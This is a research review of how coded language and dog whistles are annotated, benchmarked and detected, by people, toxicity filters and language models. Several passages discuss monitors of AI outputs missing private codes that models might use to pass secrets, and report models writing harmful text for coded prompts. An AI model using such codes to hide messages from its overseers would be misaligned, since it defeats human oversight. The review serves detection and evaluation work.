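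Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, took less care over individual posts because they wanted to find new terms, using part of the glossary as a seed list. They selected 1 million of the 7 million tweets in one collection because each contained a glossary term. Many of these tweets must use the term innocently. That does limited harm when the goal is a list of terms, but it would ruin a test of whether a detector can classify each tweet.

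Referential speech needs its own label. In Kruk and colleagues' example, Representative Cynthia McKinney told the House in 2001 that people in the Muslim world feared America's "terrorist campaign" would become a war against Islam. Labeling her sentence an ordinary coded use would be unfair because she was drawing attention to prejudice, but labeling it innocent would hide the coded meaning. With three labels, a tester can see whether a detector's false alarms come from people discussing soybeans or from people discussing the use of "soy" as an insult for liberal men.

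Filters for openly abusive language have the same difficulty. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites a 2018 study in which one class of false alarms came from people who mentioned a toxic phrase, for instance to say they had deleted a comment containing it.

Kruk and colleagues' example of an intentional dog whistle is less convincing. In 2003 Senator Robert Byrd warned that Americans would face a greater threat from terrorists waiting for a chance to cripple the economy. The sentence doesn't mention Muslims, and many readers would call it innocent. The rest of the speech might show whether the warning was coded, but the dataset has only a short excerpt.

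### Choosing annotators

Kruk and colleagues also gave their 100 examples to 62 crowdworkers, who judged correctly about two-thirds of the time whether a sentence contained a dog whistle. The simple word search would have done better. Crowdworkers are therefore a poor source of labels for coded meaning, but their answers are good evidence of what the out-group misses. A tester could get the coded meaning from experts and then ask crowdworkers what they thought the sentence meant. The coded meaning is hardly covert if most of them recover it.

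de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, used experts. They collected 19.4 million posts from two forums: Incels, which is misogynistic, and Stormfront, which is white supremacist. A statistical method picked out 3,050 words from each forum that were likely to matter to the group. Sociologists with doctoral-level expertise in these groups' online language then read ten posts for each word and decided whether it was in-group language. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. The remaining words are useful too, since an expert has looked at each one and rejected it.

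The experts judged whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. This test nearly matches McCready's account of a persona signal, so it should catch type I cases that an annotator looking for hidden messages would miss. It is less suited to the dog whistles that politicians use. Many of the accepted words are inventions such as "gymcel", which have no ordinary meaning that could conceal the coded one.

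Each full list was labelled by only one expert. The team had first compared each expert's labels for 50 words with those of one of the researchers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for one expert and 0.79 for the other. So a second expert would probably have labelled some words differently.

Many words in the Incels list are also similar to each other. Of the 1,401 words, 570 contain one of seven fragments such as "cel", "maxx" and "chad". If some of these words are in a detector's training data and others are in the test set, the detector can classify the test words correctly by recognising the fragment. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar problem in its tests of trained classifiers by keeping all posts collected with the same keyword on one side of the train-test split.

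### Newer datasets and other languages

Research still focuses mostly on English. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that Italian and German were a distant second and third. *Blow the Dog Whistle* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early Chinese dataset for creating and understanding cant, and a more recent Chinese dataset uses restaurant reviews.

Some Chinese-speaking customers on Google Maps hide complaints in reviews that look positive or neutral. One wrote "newspaper eat", a literal translation of *bao chi*, which is what *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like when said quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, started with 23 such reviews that people had shared on social media or reported in the news. They also read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found 19 (0.35%) that used a code.

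At that rate they would have had to read about a quarter of a million reviews to find 900 coded ones. Instead, they listed 100 coded phrases from the examples they had and searched a larger collection for those phrases. They read the results, added any new phrases to the list, and repeated the process until they found nothing more. They also read reviews whose English translation contained untranslated Chinese sounds, which could turn up codes unrelated to those on the list. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain a code.

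Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded, with a kappa of 0.99. Most of their disagreements were about dialect. One candidate was a Beijing expression that puzzles outsiders but doesn't disguise anything. A language model's odd phrasing may likewise be a habit rather than a code. Unlike political speeches, the reviews also come with star ratings, which help identify the coded ones. If a one-star review seems to praise the food, the praise is probably insincere.

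Firoozfar and colleagues collected 2,000 English posts, 600 from Bluesky between October 2025 and January 2026 and 1,400 from TikTok between March and May 2026. Some posts contained a term from a broad list of likely codes, and the rest were a random sample. Annotators labeled each post from its context, not from the list. They agreed with a kappa of 0.852 and found a code in 44.8% of the posts. Many of these codes, such as a row of emojis that stands for "porn star", exist to get past moderation software. Such a code may have no innocent use to compare it with.

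Firoozfar and colleagues also used 800 of the Chinese reviews, 392 of them coded, so similar reviews have appeared at three base rates: 0.35% in the original sample, 11.6% in the full dataset and 49% in the set of 800. A detector that caught 90% of coded reviews and flagged 5% of innocent ones would have a precision of about 6% on the first, 70% on the second and 95% on the third. A tester who enriches a dataset should therefore also label an unfiltered sample, as Wan and colleagues did. That sample should preferably be large, because with only 19 coded reviews in the original sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.2% and 0.55%.

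### Remembering the answer

The glossary is on a public website, with the coded meaning beside each term. A language model trained since 2023 was probably trained on it, along with many of the articles and wikis it draws on. Having a test's answers in the training data is called contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memorisation rather than inference. Mendelsohn and colleagues worried about this with GPT-3 even though they tested it before publishing the glossary, because it might have memorised articles and posts that exposed particular terms.

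Testers can find out how much of a model's score comes from memory by asking the model to define a term without context, then asking again with examples of the term in use. If the model is working from context, the examples should improve its definition.

Kruk and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which gave fully correct definitions for 69.2% of terms both without examples and with three to seven coded examples of each. The model seems to have relied on memory, although, judging from the percentages, they tested only 13 terms. In contrast, de Kock and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.3 defined Incels terms correctly 44.7% of the time without context and 90.3% of the time with ten posts. The posts probably helped a lot, but the prompt that included them also named the forum and its ideology, which may explain some of the improvement.

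Another option is to use terms that appeared after the model's training data ends. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) has 2,505 new English words and phrases from about 2020 to 2023, with plans to keep adding newer ones. *KoNeoBench* (2026) and *KoAGE* (2026) test models on new Korean words. The terms in all three are mostly ordinary vocabulary, but a list of dog whistles could also record when each term appeared.

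A possible entry is "the noticing". Blue Square Alliance (2025), an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says that extremists use the phrase to mean noticing Jewish influence and, if challenged, say they are only pointing out a pattern. Use of the phrase increased in 2025, two years after the glossary came out. But a phrase can circulate for years before it becomes popular, so the tester would have to look for its earliest coded uses. Newer models can also learn the meaning from Blue Square Alliance's online explanation.

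The newest coded terms are also the hardest to label reliably. The best evidence for a label is that several outsiders have studied the term and agree about it, but by then their explanations are likely to be in the next model's training data.

### Inventing a code

Testers can avoid both problems by making up the code themselves. For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways, with five degrees of disguise for each way, which gave them 700 messages whose meaning they already knew.

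A tester could also invent the second meaning. Suppose that, in a set of made-up company emails, five employees write "the north car park is full" to warn each other that an auditor is coming, while everyone else means it literally. The tester knows the correct label for every email, the code is not in any model's training data, and the coded and innocent uses have identical wording. The tester can also decide how much evidence to give the detector. Given twenty earlier emails and a record of what the recipients did after each, a careful reader might notice that the five employees start shredding documents when one of them sends the message. Nobody could identify the code from a single email with no background, so a detector's failure on that email would not be evidence of a flaw in the detector.

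However, invented codes may not resemble real ones. People drop a dog whistle once too many outsiders recognise it, so those still in use have been selected for being hard to recognise, unlike a tester's inventions. Real dog whistles also draw on shared history and stereotypes. A reader who has never seen "cosmopolitan" used as a code might guess its meaning from old claims that Jews are disloyal, but nothing about a car park suggests an auditor. The lack of such a link could make an invented code harder to detect than a real one, or easier if the tester has to force the phrase into emails where it doesn't belong.

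A compromise would be to replace the term with an unrelated word in real posts, both coded and innocent. The writers, the forum and the rest of each post would stay the same, but a model could no longer identify the coded uses just by remembering the glossary. This wouldn't work for every post, because a model might recognise the original term from the words around it, and some replacements would produce nonsense.

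Invented codes probably suit AI outputs better than political speech, because two models could also settle on a code that has no history. Innocent examples are also much easier to get from a model. A tester can run it on the same task a thousand times with a secret to pass on and a thousand times without one, but can't get Hawley to repeat his speech without a hidden meaning. Researchers can also train a model to use a codeword, though it may then use the word more regularly, and so more noticeably, than a model that started using one on its own.

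## Testing detectors and chatbots on known codes

Even when a code is already in a glossary, a detector can succeed or fail separately at noticing that a text is coded, identifying the coded term, explaining what the term means to the in-group, and acting on that knowledge, for example by flagging a post or declining to write more like it. A good score on one of these tasks is only weak evidence of how the detector will do on the others.

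Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 five real messages from their glossary and asked it to identify the dog whistle in each. It got the term and the meaning right for Hawley's "cosmopolitan" and Ryan's "inner cities". It recognised the hostility to transgender people in a post with the hashtag #IStandWithJKRowling, but attributed it to the wrong words. In another post, it connected a row of coloured hearts with the campaign for women's votes, but missed what they signal to opponents of transgender rights. The last message asked "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 suspected white supremacy, but only because it thought the message referred to a hand sign. A filter that made the same mistake would have flagged this post correctly but would probably miss others like it.

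### GPT-3 and the word "secretly"

The same team had already tested GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on explaining terms without any context. They had it complete sentences of the form "'cosmopolitan' means" for 480 terms and variants. Some prompts began with one of five definitions of a dog whistle, and some had "secretly means" in place of "means". Mendelsohn then read all 5,760 answers to see which ones contained the covert meaning:

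| | "means" | "secretly means" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5% measures how often the covert meaning comes up when nobody has asked for it. It isn't really a failure, since most people asked what "cosmopolitan" means would also give the dictionary meaning. The other three figures are closer to a test of knowledge, but they depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Even the choice of definition made a difference, with Merriam-Webster's giving 43.8% and Wikipedia's 53.4%. For 80.3% of the terms, at least one of the twelve prompts drew out the covert meaning, so testing with a single prompt may badly underestimate what a model has learned.

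GPT-3 was much weaker on internet slang, giving the covert meaning in 29.4% of its answers about informal terms, compared with 56.0% for formal ones. Adding "secretly" hardly helped with slang, which suggests that GPT-3 had never learned many of those meanings. It did best (61.8%) on people and institutions that stand for a group, such as George Soros, and poorly (26.1%) on arbitrary substitutes for a group's name. These substitutes are probably the closest thing in the glossary to a code that two language models might settle on, because nothing about the words points to their meaning.

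### The same sentences for people and models

For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk and colleagues tested noticing, picking out and explaining on the 100 sentences, half of them coded, that they also gave to the 62 crowdworkers. They ran four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral, with and without worked examples in the prompt. At noticing whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, Gemini with examples was right 86.7% of the time and GPT-4 86.6%, which on 100 sentences is a tie. The crowdworkers managed 66.8%. At explaining the term, the best F1 score was Gemini's 73.5. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 100 as a perfect score.)

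Accuracy hides how steeply performance fell from one step to the next. A model that correctly finds no dog whistle in an innocent sentence gets credit for that sentence at every step, so about half the test never gets any harder. The accuracy and F1 scores together are enough to work out roughly how many coded sentences each reader got right:

| | Noticed, of about 50 coded sentences | Picked out the right term | Gave the right meaning | Wrongly flagged, of about 50 innocent sentences |
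|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 31 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 45 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 45 | 30 | 26 | 10 |
| Gemini, with examples | 49 | 38 | 36 | 13 |

Without examples, GPT-4 noticed 45 coded sentences but could explain only 13. The models had often reacted to another provocative phrase in the sentence. The crowdworkers did slightly worse still, even though they only had to choose the term and its meaning from a list of seven options, while the models had to produce both.

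The examples made Gemini more likely to flag both coded and innocent sentences. With them, it caught nearly all the coded sentences; without them, it caught 38 and wrongly flagged 7 innocent ones. If 1% of uses are coded, a detector that catches 98% of coded uses and flags 26% of innocent ones has a precision of about 4%. Real innocent uses may be harder to classify than the innocent sentences in this test, since only half of those contained a glossary term. If all of Gemini's false alarms were among the sentences that did, it flagged about half of them.

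The models ranked differently on the sorting task that Kruk and colleagues used to build their dataset. In this task, the prompt supplied the term and its coded meaning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well, but Gemini, which had been the best at explaining terms, did poorly, largely because its answers changed from one run to the next. Because the model that is best at explaining codes may not be the best at sorting posts, a tester choosing a model for a monitor should test candidates on the job the monitor will do.

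### Later models and more context

de Kock and colleagues asked seven open models whether each of 3,050 words from an extremist forum was in-group language. Llama-3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 on words from Incels and 64.4 on words from Stormfront. It looks as if the model knew Incels better, but 46% of the Incels words were in-group language and only 13% of the Stormfront ones. A program that flagged every word would score 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront. By that comparison Llama added 17 points on the first forum and 41 on the second. Its score on Incels also fell to 71.0 when the team removed the positive words built from common fragments such as "cel" and "maxx".

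Full instructions, which named the forum and its ideology, raised F1 by about ten points. Adding posts that used the word raised recall for most models but lowered precision. The team suspect this happened because the prompt included the source of the posts, and a word from an extremist forum looks suspicious whatever it means.

Posts were more useful for explaining words. Llama defined 73.5% of Stormfront terms correctly when given ten posts for each, but the posts did not always reveal a term's meaning. "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which no reader could work out from seeing it at the end of a message. For "apache", which refers to a joke about transgender people, all ten posts were about helicopters. In a few cases the model refused to define a term because it was hateful, mostly when the prompt gave no research reason for asking. Testers should count refusals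 separately, because a monitor that refuses to interpret a text has neither cleared nor flagged it.

The models also sometimes classified the same word differently when the question changed. When de Kock and colleagues showed them a post and asked them to list its in-group words, their classification of the target word matched the earlier one in 71% of Incels cases and 79% of Stormfront cases.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. Many of these tweets are openly abusive, so the scores don't show how well the models detect dog whistles. The most useful finding is that instructions on how to read a tweet worked better than a longer official definition with examples, which helped some models and made others worse. The instructions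 told the models to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, check whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or calling it out, and consider the writer's attitude to Jews. With that prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs, the best model's F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

These tests differ too much in their terms, texts and scoring to show how fast models are improving. Models tested in 2025 seem much better than GPT-3 at working out a meaning from examples, but they still raise too many false alarms. The newest models with dog whistle results in this report, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, date from 2025 and are already old by late 2026 standards. Current models would probably be better at explaining the terms in a public glossary, but it is harder to guess whether they would act on that knowledge unprompted.

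### What toxicity filters react to

Perspective API, a free toxicity filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates, such as "[group] are disgusting", and filled the gap with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They then scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective API. The sentences with dog whistles got the lowest average toxicity scores, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

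More surprisingly, slurs, especially antisemitic ones, scored lower on average than ordinary group names. Perspective may not have recognised some of them as referring to a group. If so, some of its trouble with dog whistles comes from unfamiliar vocabulary and has less to do with hidden meaning.

The test is also a little unfair to Perspective. Real dog whistles seldom appear in sentences like "cosmopolitans are disgusting", and a reader who took that one literally would see a rude remark about well-travelled people. If Perspective is meant to predict how an ordinary reader would react, a lower score may be accurate. But a filter trained on ordinary readers' reactions will tend to miss the coded meanings those readers miss. The test can be repeated on the live service only until it closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

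A later audit covered more services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran five commercial filters on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences that imply contempt for a group without using slurs. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft's filter 63.9%, Amazon's 51.9% and Google's 35.5%. Google's filter also flagged 39.1% of the harmless sentences. (The audit lists OpenAI's filter as missing 33.2%, but its accuracy of 70.3% implies a figure nearer 54%.)

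Perspective's result depends a lot on the cutoff. It flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences. It ranked the sentences fairly well, with a randomly chosen hateful sentence having about an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and a lower cutoff would have caught many more hateful sentences. Anyone comparing detectors should check several cutoffs before concluding that one of them can't detect a code.

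Hartmann and colleagues then hid words from the filters to estimate which ones had caused the mistakes. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" made the filters more likely to judge harmless sentences hateful, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made them more likely to judge hateful sentences harmless. The two researchers who read a sample of the misses also sorted them by cause. For each service, between 8% and 15% of the sampled misses involved an unfamiliar way of naming the group.

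This is a problem for detecting dog whistles, which often replace the group's name with something respectable. "Sex-based rights," for example, mentions rights but not transgender people. ToxiGen isn't a test of dog whistles, though. One of its sentences ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Nobody needs inside knowledge to understand that sentence or could credibly deny its meaning, so a filter that misses it has failed at an easier task than decoding a dog whistle.

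### DogBench

A chatbot asked for a speech supporting "sex-based rights" could write it, refuse, or discuss how different people understand the phrase. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DogBench, a benchmark for testing how models respond to such requests.

Liu and colleagues wrote 50 templates, such as "Write an editorial supporting [term]" and "Create a joke about [term]". Each template has a category (role-play, opinion, humour or story) and a stance towards the term (for, against or neutral). They filled the templates with terms from the glossary to make 11,150 coded prompts, which works out at 223 terms. For comparison, they filled the same templates with openly offensive words from the HurtLex list to make 5,900 toxic prompts. They ran ten models on the prompts and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether each reply was a refusal,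 harmless or harmful.

On average, 16.70% of replies to coded prompts were harmful, against 3.83% of replies to toxic ones. Every model did worse on the coded prompts:

| Model | Harmful replies to coded prompts | Harmful replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.59% | 7.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.93% | 4.17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.75% | 4.37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 18.44% | 3.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.78% | 5.80% |
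| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.99% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.17% | 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.09% | 3.09% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.69% | 1.54% |
| Phi-4 | 11.76% | 2.53% |

Coded prompts in the humour category led to harmful replies most often, at 21.54%, and those in the opinion category least often, at 11.75%. Prompts in favour of the term led to harmful replies 21.25% of the time, compared with 13.50% for prompts against it.

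Larger models were no safer. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version did worse on coded prompts than its 8-billion one, and the larger Qwen2.5 did slightly worse than the smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at identifying the hidden intent, and so more likely to produce harmful text when their safety training doesn't cover it. They may be right, but they didn't test which models could interpret the terms. Larger models might instead have done worse because they write fuller and more persuasive editorials.

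The published percentages also suggest that the results come from far fewer than 223 terms. For the template that asks the model to explain a term's implicit meaning, every model's rate of harmful replies is 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%. These rates match zero, one and two out of 36, and no whole number out of 223 gives 2.78%. Many of the other rates also fit 36 coded terms and 35 toxic ones. With about 1,800 coded replies per model, the 0.9-point gap between the two Qwen2.5 models could easily be chance. The 3-point gap between the two Llama models is less likely to be chance, but replies about the same term tend to go wrong together, so it is weaker evidence than the same gap across independent replies would be. DogBench found no gain from size, but it did not show that larger models are worse.

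### Is a fourfold difference really there?

The judge had two harmful grades, implicit and explicit, for replies to coded prompts, but only one for replies to toxic prompts. Its instructions for coded prompts included the term's hidden meaning, while for toxic prompts it received only the reply and the term.

The judge found implicit harm in 16.45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to coded prompts and explicit harm in only 0.33%. It found harm in 5.80% of the replies to toxic prompts. Counting only explicit harm for the coded prompts would make them look far safer than the toxic ones. That comparison would also be unfair, because replies that "normalize" harmful attitudes count as harmful under the instructions for toxic prompts, and some of the 5.80% may be no more explicit than that. Still, almost all the harm found in replies to coded prompts was implicit, and the judge could identify it only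 by using the hidden meaning.

The choice of terms makes this worse. The list includes "school choice", "religious freedom", "property rights" and "cut taxes". A model asked for an editorial supporting school choice might write about exam results and what parents want. The judge, having read the covert meaning, must decide whether the editorial defends a policy that signals exclusion when read in that light, and could reasonably decide that it does. But the same editorial, with the same grade, might come from a model that couldn't recognise the code, one that recognised it and went along with its covert meaning, or one that understood the code but interpreted the request as being about schools.

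Liu and colleagues could reasonably answer that the model's knowledge doesn't matter, because an in-group reader would get the message either way. But then the benchmark needs evidence that people who know the code take something from the editorial that others don't, and the judge's grade doesn't establish that.

The stance labels have a similar weakness. People who use "gender ideology" or "critical race theory" as a code usually oppose what they are naming. For those terms, "write an editorial opposing" may be the more dangerous request, although DogBench labels it as critical. This may partly explain why 13.50% of replies to prompts against a term were still harmful.

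Liu and colleagues checked the judge against people, who agreed with it on 92.6% of 500 replies. However, most replies are harmless or refusals, so high agreement is fairly easy to reach. The agreement also shows only that the judge applied the grades much as people would, not that a harmful reply on one scale is equivalent to a harmful reply on the other.

Two further controls would settle most of this. A tester could add ordinary phrases with no known code, such as "smaller class sizes", and give the judge an invented hidden meaning for each. If the judge found implicit harm in 15% of the replies, the DogBench figure would mostly reflect the judge's instructions. The tester could also spell out the covert meaning of each real term, ask for an editorial supporting it, and grade all the replies on one scale. If models refused the open version but wrote the coded one, and the hostile message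 was still recognisable, that would be strong evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion.

Even without these controls, DogBench is evidence that models will often write supportive text about a term that some readers take as a code, which matters to a company that runs a chatbot. It remains unclear how much of this is a failure to hear the dog whistle, as the paper's title puts it.

### Knowing a code and using the knowledge

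A detector may miss a code because it lacks the information needed to recognise it. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a French message about something being "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". GPT-4o-mini interpreted it as a remark about prices. In some French online communities, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, and a human annotator who didn't know this would probably have made the same mistake. The annotators who labelled Patel and colleagues' tweets could look at replies, images and links that were not given to the models. In some cases where a model missed an antisemitic tweet, its explanation included a request for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that the tweet needed it. It would be wrong to count these misses as failures of understanding, though a monitor that lacks the context will still miss such tweets.

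Extra context can mislead a detector as well. In a sample of 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged, Patel and colleagues attributed 28% of the errors to offensive language, tone or stereotypes and 25% to quotation or news reporting. One writer mocked the idea that George Soros controls all Jews, and every model called the tweet antisemitic. Another regretted missing a giveaway honouring the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles a slur. The models could recognise the stereotype and the slur but failed to identify how each writer was using the words.

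The opposite failure occurs when a model has learned a code's meaning but doesn't produce it without a hint. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in more than half of its answers when the prompt included both a definition and "secretly", but in only 8.5% when it had neither. DogBench may contain many such failures, but its design can't separate them from cases where the model never learned the meaning. The template that asks for a term's implicit meaning almost never led to a harmful reply, but that doesn't prove the models had learned the meaning, because a polite but wrong explanation also counts as harmless.

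A tester can measure the two failures separately by asking the model to explain each term in one conversation and giving it the real task in another, so that the questions don't cue it to the code. Suppose a model is tested on 100 terms and 100 coded posts, one for each term. It explains 80 of the terms correctly but flags only 45 of the posts. If 44 of those 45 posts use terms it could explain, then it missed 36 posts with terms it could explain and 19 with terms it couldn't. A longer glossary could fix at most those 19 misses. The other 36 call for a different prompt or different training. The tester should also run posts that use the same terms innocently, because a prompt that tells the model to look for codes will raise false alarms too.

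Most monitors of AI outputs get a general instruction, such as to look for anything harmful or deceptive. This is closer to asking GPT-3 what a word "means" than what it "secretly means", so a monitor may overlook a borrowed code that it could explain if asked. One fairly easy remedy is to also ask, for each output, whether any phrase has a special meaning for some group of readers and who would be likely to use it that way. With a private code, the monitor has no stored meaning to recall, so this question can help only if the surrounding text reveals the code.

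## Searching for codes that are on no list

Discovery is the search for codes that nobody has listed yet. The searcher starts with a large body of text and usually a few known codes, called seeds. The search produces a list of terms, which someone still has to check and then look for in individual texts.

### Neighbours of a known code

The simplest method uses word vectors. A program such as Word2Vec processes the text and gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The searcher then looks up the words whose lists are closest to that of each seed word. If "globalist" is a seed and people complain about "bankers" in similar sentences, "bankers" should come up. Sasse and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbours of each seed, then the ten nearest neighbours of each of those, and so on for ten rounds. They got their best scores after one or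 two rounds, because later rounds mostly added wrong words.

A word gets only one vector for all its uses, which is a serious problem when it has two meanings. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, give the example of "ice", which is slang for methamphetamine. Most people who write "ice" mean frozen water, so the vector mostly reflects that meaning. Slang with a single meaning, such as "ammo", is easier to find. Dog whistles have an ordinary meaning by definition, so many of them will be hard to find for the same reason as "ice".

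### Filling in the blank

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at sentences one at a time. They start with plain words for a forbidden subject, such as the names of drugs, and blank them out wherever they occur. They then discard sentences that reveal too little about the missing word, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", and keep more telling ones, such as a sentence about a former ___ addict, which is almost certainly about a drug. A masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words, then proposes words for the remaining blanks. In their best results, 40–45% of the top 20 proposals were on a list of known euphemisms. Some of the others were real euphemisms that the list had missed.

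The method did far worse on dog whistles. Sasse and colleagues ran it on tweets with known dog whistles blanked out, and at its best setting only 0.5% of its proposals were right. They attribute this to the model's restriction to single words from its own vocabulary, but a version that could propose phrases was hardly better. Another likely reason is that dog whistles, unlike drug names, can rarely replace one another in a sentence. "Heroin", "coke" or "ice" would fit in a dealer's offer, but few sentences about "sex-based rights" would still make sense if "Federal Reserve" replaced that phrase.

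### Who uses a word, and when

A code also leaves evidence in who uses it. de Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, measures how much more often each user writes a word than people on Reddit generally do:

score(user, word) = log [ P(word | user) / P(word) ], or 0 if that is negative

If a word makes up one in 100,000 words on Reddit but one in 1,000 of a particular user's, the ratio is 100 and the score is its natural logarithm, about 4.6. The method calculates these scores month by month and compresses them into a vector for each user and each word. It then sorts the users into clusters and rates each word by its strongest link to any cluster in any month. A word that was closely linked to one cluster for only one month can therefore still rank highly.

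The data came from 50 Reddit forums, most of them hostile to women, over nine months. With users split into five clusters, the method reached an average precision of 0.77, where 1 would mean that every in-group word ranked above every other word. Searching for neighbours of known terms scored 0.56, barely better than a random order (0.52). Treating all the users as one group gave 0.63, which suggests that much of the vocabulary belongs to factions. Adding data on which users replied in the same threads made no real difference.

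These scores mostly measure how well the method finds invented words. The test excluded any word in a 400,000-word vocabulary drawn from news and Wikipedia, unless it was already in a published list, because invented words such as "foid", an insulting term for a woman, are easier to label. The method can also rank ordinary words such as "cosmopolitan", but the test gives little evidence of how well. de Kock and colleagues later used the method to choose the 3,050 candidates from each extremist forum that they gave to experts. The experts read about two candidates for every word they accepted from Incels, and nearly eight for every word they accepted from Stormfront.

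### The same word in two communities

A searcher with no known codes to start from can compare how two groups use the same word. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier system, CantReader, which looks for words that appear in very different contexts in a criminal marketplace and in ordinary text such as Wikipedia. On Zhu and colleagues' data, it performed worse than the fill-in-the-blank method.

Researchers in Gothenburg have studied how differently people understand dog whistles in Swedish. They began with a survey that asked 900 people to replace a possible dog whistle in a sentence with their own words, keeping the meaning. Some people took *återvandring* ("re-migration") to mean a voluntary return, while others wrote something like "deportation". In 2022, Niclas Hertzberg and colleagues showed that a classifier could reliably separate in-group answers from out-group ones in this kind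 of replacement test.

Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, used the in-group answers to track three words in two online forums from 2010 to 2024. For each quarter they averaged the vectors of the sentences containing the word and measured the angle θ between that average and the average vector of the in-group answers. They call the result intensity:

intensity = 1 − θ/π

An intensity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The forums were Flashback, which has a strong anti-immigrant streak, and Familjeliv, mainly about family life. For "re-migration" and *berika* ("enrich", said ironically of immigrants), changes on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later. Changes on Familjeliv didn't predict changes on Flashback for any of the words.

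If this pattern is common, moderators of a mainstream site could get several months' warning by reading a more radical one. But the evidence is thin. The third word, "globalist", didn't clearly follow the pattern, perhaps because people on Familjeliv already avoided it as antisemitic. It appeared there only 122 times in the whole period. The team had to fill in values for the quarters when nobody used it, and had to do the same for "re-migration", so "enrich" is the only solid case. Some outside event could also have affected Flashback first and Familjeliv later.

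These studies track words that people already suspect. *Tracking dogwhistles online and through time using distributional semantics* (Boholm, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) covers the same subject. Discovering new codes this way would require measuring every word and inspecting those that differ or change most. But many words change for innocent reasons, and some change a great deal, as "corona" did in 2020.

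### EarShot and the FETCH benchmark

Sasse and colleagues built EarShot, which looks for dog whistles in posts that resemble known examples. It turns each post into a vector that represents the whole post's meaning, finds the posts that contain known dog whistles, and retrieves the nearest neighbour of each. In the direct version, a language model reads the retrieved posts and lists any dog whistles. The filtered version first discards posts that a toxicity classifier doesn't rate as hateful, or that a language model classifies as containing no dog whistle. A keyword program then extracts the most important words from the rest.

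The FETCH benchmark, created to compare EarShot with older methods, has three collections of posts. The first has about 16,000 coded Reddit posts from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the alt-right. The third, called "realistic", has 7 million tweets, including the million chosen because they contain a listed term. In each collection, a fifth of the terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary served as seeds and the rest were targets.

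The main score is F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision, to spare human reviewers. The best results for each method, out of 100, were:

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 5.91 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| Masked language model, single words | 1.14 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Masked language model, phrases | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| EarShot, filtered | 14.55 | 5.70 | 4.63 |
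| EarShot, direct | 23.29 | 3.52 | 1.17 |

The top score falls from 23.29 on Reddit to 5.70 on Gab and 4.63 on Twitter as codes become rarer, but the Gab and Twitter scores rest on very few terms. The published percentages fit 238 targets on Reddit, 243 on Gab and 136 on Twitter. The paper lists far fewer terms for Gab, but the percentages don't fit that count. If the fitted counts are right, four of 27 proposals were correct on Gab and two of 20 on Twitter. The two on Twitter were apparently "illegal aliens" and "illegal immigrants", both already well known. A couple of lucky guesses could have reversed the order of Gab and Twitter. The direct version's steady fall is better evidence that rarity matters, because it found dozens of terms in each collection.

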